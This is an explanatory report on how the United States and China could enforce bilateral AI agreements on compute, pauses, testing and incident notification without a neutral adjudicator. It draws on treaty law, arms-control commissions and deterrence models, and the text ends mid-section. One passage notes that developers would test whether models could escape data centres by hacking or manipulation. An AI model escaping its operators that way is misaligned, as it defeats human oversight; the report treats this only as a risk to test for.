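# Enforcing bilateral agreements on AI compute and testing without a third-party adjudicator

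## What a bilateral AI agreement would contain, and where talks stand

In a bilateral AI agreement, two states, in practice the United States and China, would accept limits on how they develop artificial intelligence, or duties to test it and to warn each other when something goes wrong. No such agreement with binding limits exists, but researchers have drafted several, and in May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The drafts and the plans for talks show in some detail what an agreement would contain. It is much harder to say how either state could hold the other to it without a third-party adjudicator, meaning a court, tribunal or neutral body whose rulings both have agreed to accept.

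Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic build in the United States and that DeepSeek and Alibaba are trying to match in China. Developers train these models by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. One can count compute in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Most proposals focus on hardware because a frontier training run takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a data centre large enough for that is much harder to hide than code, which fits on a memory stick.

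Most of this hardware is in the United States and China, and the United States has far more of it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters (groups of chips wired to work together) were in the United States in May 2025, and China was mobilising to close the gap. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. Companies build so quickly that the count is already old, but the ranking probably still holds.

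The other reason to start with the United States and China is that China is close behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A two-party agreement would therefore buy time, but other countries would have to join, willingly or under pressure, before that time ran out.

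### Four kinds of commitment

A compute agreement limits how much compute a party may use for AI training or research, or pauses such work altogether. Scher and colleagues have drafted the most detailed limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence (AI smarter than people at every cognitive task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods, and their draft is accordingly strict. States would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, well below what went into the leading models of 2025. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To make the ceiling verifiable, states would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip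 used as the common unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, and training might get half of that out of it. At that rate, sixteen of them perform about $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second and would take about four years to reach the strict threshold of $10^{24}$, but only about two weeks to reach the lower one. The cap on cluster size is therefore mostly enough by itself to prevent runs above the strict threshold, whereas the duty to seek approval for a run between the two thresholds depends on the developer's honesty or on somebody noticing.

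Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so the draft also restricts research that would advance frontier AI or undermine the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think states could police this because few people have the skills to do such research, likely thousands or tens of thousands. The research restriction is nonetheless the most intrusive part of the draft. Ordinary users would notice less. As *The Closing Window* (2026) restates the scheme, people could keep running existing models, on the premise that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If that premise is wrong, even small clusters able to run a dangerous model would need monitoring.

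A pause stops AI development at some capability level for a time. Plan A, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026, is built around a pause. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. Until the pause, models keep improving under a ceiling that both governments raise together.

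For this to work, each side must know where the other's chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes a method. The two states first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. They trace existing chips through the sellers' customer records, then move nearly all of them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where the other side's auditors may inspect the machines and install monitoring equipment. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is hidden capacity, meaning AI chips outside the declared and monitored facilities. A state could use it for a breakout, a secret advance meant to win a decisive lead before the other party can respond, but the planners calculate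 that this would take more than ten years. A state could not easily use ordinary devices instead, since training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, according to a Plan A estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Those are the planners' own figures, and nobody has yet tried to count a rival's chips while the rival was trying to hide some. The monitoring equipment is also unfinished, and the contributor expects it to take one or two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, is more pessimistic and says that the international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet exist in a form fit for the purpose.

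A testing agreement is a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities before release and to act on the results or share them. Plan A needs something of the kind because a ceiling on capability can't be enforced unless someone measures capability. During its pause, developers would also test whether their models could escape the data centres by hacking or manipulation, and would keep them from becoming capable enough to do so. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on tests much less. Its inspectors look more at how a developer trains a medium-sized model, and whether the methods are on an approved list, than at what the model can do afterwards. The choice matters for enforcement because two hostile governments may well disagree about what a test result means, though they can at least agree on what a chip is.

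The last kind of commitment is to notify the other side of incidents, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control or attacking a foreign network. This is the least restrictive of the four, since each party remains free to build what it likes. It is also the only one on which the United States and China have reached any agreement, though only in outline.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their plan does not yet exist. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's team members individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and put the chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. Friedman objects that a plan cannot test a policy while assuming the political change the policy depends on. That seems right as a criticism of Plan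 A as a forecast, but it applies less to the list of terms, which any serious agreement would have to resemble in some respects.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed extending this understanding into a regular dialogue on military AI. The talks then lapsed until May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with President Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry announcement reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and science officials ran the first round of talks, but in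 2026 the two countries' trade negotiation teams have done most of the coordination on AI, according to a Fudan University commentary that cites Reuters. The commentary therefore expects the new talks to lean towards export controls.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the most definite text so far. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. ("Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the narrower sense used above.) The two countries also agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry gave much the same account as part of an eight-point consensus, but said of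 the new name only that it respected the American wording. Neither government has said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

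On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in prepared remarks that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Expecting to exchange practices does not require anyone to test anything, and six weeks after the summit the two sides had still only agreed to establish the channel.

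Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans were to take part in any military decision AI makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. The written statements released after the talks don't settle which version the presidents meant, because none of them included the agreement, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, which is consistent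 with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

The November exchange may have taken place, if the phrase in the September fact sheet meant the leaders' own meeting, as the Korea Times had read it. Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that AI had come up. But as of 4 December 2026 there appears to be no public report that officials have compared their testing methods or that the incident channel is operating, though either could have happened quietly. The next news may come at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the presidents expect to meet again. Not everyone expects much from it. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen, a China scholar in Taiwan, describes Beijing's aim in this year's summits as dragging things out and continuing to talk.

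The United States and China have no agreement that limits compute or creates a binding duty to test models, and neither government has agreed to pause anything.

### Why neither government is offering to slow down

American officials object that slowing down would give away their country's lead. At the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent also argues that staying ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use.

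Beijing has issued no comparably blunt refusal, but it has not offered to slow down either. When its foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, it listed promoting AI development and improving AI governance as joint tasks. China openly objects to American control over its access to chips, and two of its ministries protested in November when Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. Beijing might see a compute agreement as more of the same, because the country with the most compute would be proposing the ceiling. Plan A predicts the opposite, arguing that China is losing the race and so an enforced tie would suit it. Different people in the Chinese government could hold each view, and much would depend on whether the limit actually bound the Americans too.

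Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at present. He instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the most important decisions are domestic ones that each government makes for its own security, whatever the other does. Talks can still make both countries' systems safer, chiefly by sharing ways to test for dangerous capabilities, and they let each side see how seriously the other takes the risks. Sharing some test methods is delicate, because knowing how to test for a capability can help in building it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He also warns against letting China trade safety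 promises for looser chip controls, since a government that takes safety measures only as a concession will not carry them out well.

An agreement could build on existing measures in both countries. China requires developers to register and test their models. In the United States, companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Since July there has been plenty of dialogue but nothing binding, much as Sheehan expected.

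Parallel measures are convenient because nobody needs to enforce them across a border. If each state tests its models because it wants to, a lapse by the other is worrying but breaks no promise. Enforcement becomes necessary once a government accepts a limit, such as a compute limit or a pause, that it would drop if it thought the other had dropped it. Sheehan himself allows that parallel measures may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

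Even with better chip-counting, the stricter plans lack a neutral party to settle disputes over violations. Scher and colleagues place their agreement under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and list responses to a violation that range from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the offender's AI development. A violation here is any breach of the agreement, deliberate or not. If Washington announces that it has found an undeclared cluster in Inner Mongolia, and Beijing replies that the building holds something else, the council's only members are the accuser and the accused, and it is unclear who would act or how.

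## What an adjudicator does, and what the law lets two states do without one

Suppose Washington announces an undeclared cluster in Inner Mongolia, and Beijing denies it. If two companies had this dispute over a contract, a court would find out what is in the building, decide whether the contract forbids it, rule on whether the injured company may stop keeping its own side of the contract, and limit what that company may take in return. International tribunals do the same for states that let them. The political scientist Christina Davis (2015) describes a range of arrangements, with tribunals that rule on compliance and authorise sanctions at one end, and peer pressure and negotiation at the other. The United States and China would be near the negotiating end, and would have to find their own substitute for each thing a court does.

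Two states could do much of the fact-finding without an adjudicator. Satellites, inspectors and sales records would give each government some idea of what the other has. But neither can produce a finding that anyone else has to believe, because the evidence comes from the accuser, and the best of it may come from spies whom the government can't expose. A neutral inspectorate would help even if it had no power to rule, and disarmament treaties often provide for one. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, found in a random sample of treaties registered with the UN that 63 percent of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

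Interpretation is harder without an adjudicator. Two states can define their terms in advance and agree on clarifications later, but they have no one to decide the question when they disagree, and agreements tend to have gaps that nobody foresaw. For example, if an agreement caps the size of a training run, a developer could train several models just under the cap and then merge them. One government might count several legal runs and the other a single illegal one, and both could be sincere.

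Authorisation is the easiest function to do without, because international law already lets a state respond to a violation on its own judgement. But without a court's permission, other countries, and perhaps the violator's own public, are more likely to mistake the penalty for an act of aggression.

A tribunal can also set an exact limit on the response. In the dispute over American subsidies to Boeing, a World Trade Organization (WTO) arbitrator allowed the European Union countermeasures of up to $3,993,212,564 a year, as Third World Network reported. Without a tribunal, two states can agree on a scale of responses beforehand. If they don't, the injured state sets its own limit, and the other may treat any response it considers excessive as a new violation.

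### Why no court would hear the case

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have consented. A state can consent by agreeing to submit a single case, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the court, or by filing a declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction in general.

The United States filed a declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1946, but it excluded domestic matters and reserved the right to decide which matters were domestic. In 1984 Nicaragua relied on the declaration to sue over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. When the court held that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its declaration. The court ruled for Nicaragua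 the next year. A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. It still used the court in 1987, when it sued Italy under a treaty over the seizure of an American-owned factory. But it has since left other agreements that exposed it to suits, including the protocols on consular disputes in 2005 and diplomatic disputes in 2018.

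The People's Republic of China has never filed a declaration. The Nationalist government filed one in 1946, but Beijing told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise that declaration. When Beijing joins a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, it usually opts out of the clause, and it appears never to have been a party to a contested case there. It also refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration that the Philippines began in 2013, and rejected the award.

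Both countries have litigated often at the WTO, so neither objects to adjudication as such. But the United States blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges until the appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019. Since it won't let foreign judges make the final decision on steel tariffs, it is unlikely to let them do so on frontier AI.

The remaining option is the UN Security Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that writers on AI agreements commonly expect violations to lead to sanctions or referral to the Council. But both of these states hold a veto, so either can block enforcement against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement.

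States often avoid binding settlement even with friendlier partners. Guzman explains why in *The Cost of Credibility*. A clause that forces disputes into adjudication makes violations less likely because the violator has more to lose, but it also leaves the parties jointly worse off when a violation happens anyway. A government that can imagine breaking an AI limit in an emergency therefore has more reason to leave the clause out.

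### How often treaties provide for disputes and punishment

Many international agreements have no court. In Koremenos's sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, only about half have any provision for resolving disputes. The share is under a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. Some of these provisions require adjudication, while others only encourage friendly negotiations.

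Punishment clauses are rarer still. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, counted them in 234 agreements:

| Subject | Agreements | With a punishment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

The security figure is generous because Koremenos counts a right to complain to the Security Council as punishment, even though that right is of little use against a state with a veto. The Biological Weapons Convention qualifies on this basis.

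Koremenos also found that an agreement is more likely to contain a punishment clause when there is an incentive to cheat, and less likely when it has only two parties. The coefficients imply that a security agreement with an incentive to cheat would contain a punishment clause about 46 percent of the time if it had many parties, but only about 14 percent if it had two. The likely reason is that when one of two states cheats, the other can stop cooperating without having to coordinate with anyone.

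On this account, a treaty can rely on the threat of punishment without mentioning it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause despite an obvious temptation to cheat, and Koremenos argues that its members understood the threat implicitly. That is plausible, but the statistics offer little support for it in security matters. Of the fourteen agreements the model identified as lacking a punishment clause they should have had, half concern human rights and only one concerns security.

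An AI agreement would also be unusual in this sample. In a smaller early version of the sample, described in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009), only 8 percent of security agreements had to deal with uncertainty about what the other side was doing, which would be a central worry in an AI agreement. *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (Koremenos, 2007) found dispute clauses more common where states face uncertainty or a temptation to cheat. By that pattern, an AI agreement would usually have a dispute clause, and the United States and China would be leaving it out because of who they are.

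### Leaving, suspending and retaliating

A state that believes the other has broken a binding treaty has several lawful options, one of which is to withdraw. Arms-control treaties usually let a party withdraw after a notice period if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the other party need not agree. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is fairly short compared with other treaties, but it would feel long to a government that thought a breakout was already under way.

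Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, reprinted by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1980), also lets one party to a bilateral treaty terminate it, or suspend all or part of it, if the other commits a material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A secret training run far above the ceiling would surely qualify, and a late report on a data centre probably would not. It is less clear whether a developer's badly done tests for dangerous capabilities would qualify.

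The injured state must notify the other of its claim and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. If the other objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one within a year, either can start a conciliation procedure under Article 66. The conciliators' report is not binding, but even this procedure is unavailable between the United States and China. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and never ratified it, although it accepts much of the text as customary law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law). China joined in 1997 with a reservation to Article 66.

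Article 60 is also a blunt instrument. Suspending a compute ceiling frees both parties to race, which may be exactly what the violator wanted.

A countermeasure is more selective than suspension. Lawyers use the word more narrowly than in ordinary speech, for an act that would be illegal if the other state had not broken the law first. The treaty stays in force throughout, which is how a commentary by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, distinguishes countermeasures from suspension. A countermeasure can also breach a different treaty from the one that was violated. If China hid a cluster, for example, the United States could bar Chinese airlines from American airports, in breach of an aviation agreement, until China opened the building to inspection.

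The Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Act* (2001) set the conditions. They are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals treat many of them as customary law. In the airline example, they would work like this:

- Washington must first call on Beijing to comply. It must then announce the measure and offer to negotiate, although it may skip this second step if it urgently needs to protect its rights (Article 52).
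- The aim must be to bring Beijing back into compliance, and as far as possible Washington must choose a measure that lets it resume its own obligations afterwards (Article 49).
- The measure must not involve the threat or use of force, and must respect fundamental human rights and the inviolability of diplomats (Article 50).
- It must be commensurate with the injury (Article 51).
- It must end once Beijing has complied (Article 53).

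Article 54 preserves the right of other countries, such as American allies that want to join in, to take lawful measures. The Commission left open whether those measures include countermeasures.

The rule on force excludes bombing a data centre. It may not exclude disabling one by a cyberattack, since states disagree about when damage to computers counts as force. The most obvious response, exceeding the same ceiling, is hard to reconcile with reversibility. A government can halt a training run and delete the weights, but its engineers will remember what they learned. Yet the law otherwise favours a response in kind. In commentary that ILSA, the International Law Students Association, reproduces, the Commission observes that a countermeasure is more likely to count as necessary and proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one. Closing American sites to Chinese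 inspectors might satisfy both considerations, but each side would see less of what the other was doing.

A government often needs no legal excuse for an unfriendly act. Retorsion is conduct that is unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats, cancelling a summit or refusing to sell something the government never promised to sell. It doesn't require a previous violation and doesn't have to be proportionate. If Washington suspected cheating and tightened its limits on chip exports, that would be retorsion unless a trade agreement obliged it to sell.

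A state also needs only retorsion to respond to a breach of a non-binding understanding. The September 2026 announcement of an incident channel appears to be non-binding. If either state fails to report a serious incident, it breaks a political promise but no law, and the other can stop reporting too. Non-binding deals are easier to enforce in one respect, because a state can withdraw without having to prove anything, but a state with no grievance can withdraw just as easily.

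### The Paris flights of 1978

The standard example of proportionality is a dispute between France and the United States over a change of aircraft, set out in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). American airlines had the right to fly from the US West Coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan Am planned to fly the route six times a week, moving passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused permission because its aviation agreement with the United States allowed changes of aircraft in the two countries' territory and did not mention changes elsewhere. Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May French police surrounded its aircraft at Orly and sent it back to London with the passengers still on board.

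The next day Washington proposed binding arbitration, provided that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. On 9 May it ordered the French airlines to file their schedules. On 31 May it issued a second order, which would stop Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July for as long as France kept Pan Am out. On 11 July the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate. The agreement allowed Pan Am 95 flights each way while the case was pending and required Washington to cancel its orders.

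The ban on Air France therefore never took effect, and the arbitrators were judging little more than a threat. The Commission's commentary, in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, describes the flights as suspended, but the award records that they were not. France had accepted arbitration in principle by 13 May, more than two weeks before the order against Air France's flights. The threat therefore does not fully explain the settlement, though the date of the signature suggests that it at least hurried the lawyers.

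In December the tribunal held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the service remained continuous. It also gave a unanimous advisory opinion that the American response had been lawful. The arbitrators wrote that a countermeasure must be equivalent to some degree to the alleged breach, but that this can be judged only approximately. They thought comparing the airlines' losses was not enough, so they also weighed the principle at stake, since the United States had similar aviation agreements with many other countries. They concluded that the American measures did not seem clearly disproportionate. Paul Reuter, the arbitrator who dissented on the change of aircraft, accepted this analysis but added that one could still seriously doubt whether the measures were proportionate.

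The test is lenient but has limits. In a later case about a joint dam project on the Danube, the ICJ found that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning the work. Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river, and the court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

Counting the principle as well as the damage makes sense for airlines, where the damage is a sum of money and the principle is modest. In an AI agreement, it could leave the proportionality rule with little effect. If one state exceeded a training ceiling by a tenth, the measurable injury would be slight, but the other could reply that the principle at stake is whether anybody controls superintelligence. Measured against that, almost any response short of force would look moderate. The arbitrators also gave weight to the United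 States' offer of a quick way to settle the dispute, and said that a state taking countermeasures must do everything it can to speed up arbitration. The United States and China would have no arbitration, so that duty could not restrain them.

### Each side judges its own case

Under the 1978 award, a state may take countermeasures when "in one State's view" the other has violated an obligation. The Commission later warned that a state which acts on a mistaken view is itself responsible for breaking the law. That warning should discourage careless accusations if a court may later review them, but without a court, nobody establishes who was mistaken.

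A lawful response and a pretext can then look alike. In 2002 Mexico began to tax soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt foreign-owned makers of corn syrup. It later defended the tax as a countermeasure against American violations of the North American free trade agreement. An arbitral tribunal rejected this defence in 2007, finding that Mexico could have pressed the United States without harming investors, according to a summary in the United Nations commentary. Without a tribunal, Mexico and the companies could have gone on disputing whether the tax was enforcement or protectionism.

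The temptation would be greater with AI. A government that wanted to resume the race, perhaps because one of its own companies had made a breakthrough, would have reason to accuse the other side first, then invoke Article 60 and suspend the ceiling. A government that had really found a hidden cluster might take the same steps in the same order. Others would have to tell the two apart by details, such as whether the accuser chose a reversible measure and offered to lift it if inspectors were let into the building. Making that offer carries little risk for an honest accuser, but a dishonest one could be exposed if the other side accepts. This is perhaps the best test available, although it fails if the accused refuses because it has other secrets in the building.

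### Commissions that discuss but cannot decide

Washington and Moscow faced this difficulty for decades, and their major arms treaties set up permanent bodies to manage it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, created the Standing Consultative Commission. Three later treaties created similar bodies: the Special Verification Commission for intermediate-range missiles (1987), the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for START (1991), and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START (2010).

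The designs were much alike. Each government sent its own delegation, and either could raise conduct it found suspicious. Delegates could ask for explanations, volunteer information, and agree on technical procedures and the meaning of unclear terms. The Standing Consultative Commission met at least twice a year, and its proceedings stayed private unless both sides consented to publish them. Privacy allowed a government to correct a lapse without publicly admitting it, but it also prevented outsiders from telling groundless complaints from valid ones.

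None of these bodies could rule against a party, because every decision needed the consent of both. They had no neutral chairman to break a tie and no power to authorise a response. When delegates could not agree, as in several disputes over particular sites, the matter went back to the two governments. Such a commission can therefore only establish facts that both sides are willing to share and settle interpretations that both are willing to accept. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would start out in much the same position.

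An AI commission would also have to work faster. Two sessions a year may be enough for missile silos, which take a long time to build, but a developer could complete a large training run between sessions. The treaty could let either party call a meeting within days, but a party with something to hide could still attend and stall, asking for more details and promising to consult its capital, until the run was finished.

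## When keeping the agreement pays better than breaking it

If a commission can't issue rulings, each government decides for itself whether to keep complying, so an agreement lasts only while both find they gain more by complying than by breaking it. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the basic rule for buyers and sellers with no outside party to enforce their deal. A party breaks the deal only when the immediate gain is larger than everything it can expect to gain by keeping it, with later gains discounted. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, added that the injured party's only recourse on discovering a violation is to end the agreement.

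The United States and China would be in a similar position, except that a state can also impose penalties. The simplest threat is to end the agreement, and how well that works on its own depends on how much each side would gain by cheating.

### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two states agree to pause frontier AI development, and each can either keep pausing or advance in secret. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan put numbers on the four possible outcomes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control over the other is worth 4 more. The two states split control evenly if both pause or both race, while a state that breaks out alone takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each payoff is the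 chance of survival multiplied by what the state then has, minus its costs:

| This state | Its rival | Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| advances | pauses | T, an unanswered breakout | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| pauses | pauses | C, mutual restraint | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| advances | advances | R, a race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| pauses | advances | S, waiting while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

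Any situation with the order T > C > R > S is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, the state gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each state therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by both pausing.

The textbook way out is repetition. Suppose the two states choose again every round, and each follows a strategy known as grim trigger: it pauses until the other cheats, then races for good. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. A state that always complies gets $C$ every round, worth $C/(1-\delta)$ in total. A state that cheats gets $T$ once and $R$ ever after, worth $T + \delta R/(1-\delta)$. Complying pays at least as well when

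$$\delta \geq \frac{T-C}{T-R}.$$

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is how much the cheater's payoff drops once the other side responds. With the payoffs above, the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so even a government that cared about the next round only a third as much as the present one would comply. A round lasts as long as it takes the other side to notice and respond, so slow detection lowers $\delta$ and makes cheating more attractive.

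### When one breakout ends the game

This argument fails if the cheater wins before the other side responds. A decisive breakout would give the cheater $T$ in every later round as well, so cheating would be worth $T/(1-\delta)$ and keeping the agreement would be worth $C/(1-\delta)$. Because $T > C$, cheating would be worth more however patient the cheater is.

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the standard repeated game does not fit artificial general intelligence (AGI), because AGI would arrive once and end the game. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their version of the game, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. The threat of a permanent race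 can then deter cheating by putting those returns at risk. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, an average of 19 rounds will pass before it does, so a cheater has a good deal to lose. If the chance is 50 percent, the average is only one round. The threat therefore weakens as AGI gets closer. It also requires both countries to gain more from mutual caution than from mutual haste before AGI arrives, which is doubtful if companies earn more by releasing better models sooner.

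Root (2026) is even more pessimistic about repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. In this game, repeated play, breakthrough weapons and the option of striking first all make the rivalry less stable.

If the injured state can't rely on punishment after the fact, it has to respond before the breakout succeeds. The response window is the time available for that response.

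### Deterrence in a single round

Gan models the choice between keeping and breaking an agreement as a one-round game, so cheating can't put future cooperation at risk. A leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause development for 36 months and to accept a monitoring level $m$, the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if one side were cheating. A finding is evidence good enough to act on. Each country then complies or secretly advances. If one cheats and a finding reaches the other within its response window of $w$ months, the other restarts development and both get $R$. Otherwise the cheater gets $T$ and the other gets $S$.

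The chance of at least one finding within the window is $1-e^{-mw}$, so cheating does not pay when

$$e^{-mw}\,T + (1-e^{-mw})\,R \leq C.$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m \geq \frac{\xi}{w}, \qquad \xi = \ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

The quantity $\xi$ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it is $\ln(2.2/1.5)$, or 0.383. At the start of the pause, the leader's window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch up, so $m$ must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. Monitoring at that level is quite weak, with an average wait of 31 months for a finding and only a 32 percent chance of one within the window.

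That 32 percent chance of being caught in time is $(T-C)/(T-R)$, the same fraction as the weight a government had to put on the future in the repeated game.

Each country will also sign only if monitoring costs it no more than $C-R$, the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. Monitoring at a rate of $m$ findings a month costs each country $27m$, so neither would accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring costs each country about 0.86, so both still gain by signing.

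A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan supposes, but if a government tries a breakout anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. A state that feared a reckless or overconfident rival would want better odds, and in this example it couldn't afford them. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would require an $m$ of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even if both spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed about half the time. Penalties agreed in advance would make a caught cheater worse off, and so lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, but they would not make a breakout any easier to catch.

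### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In this model, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas as they spread. When the leader stops, that contribution falls toward zero as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

During the pause the gap in capability stays the same, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research go twice as fast. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with and needs less time to catch up:

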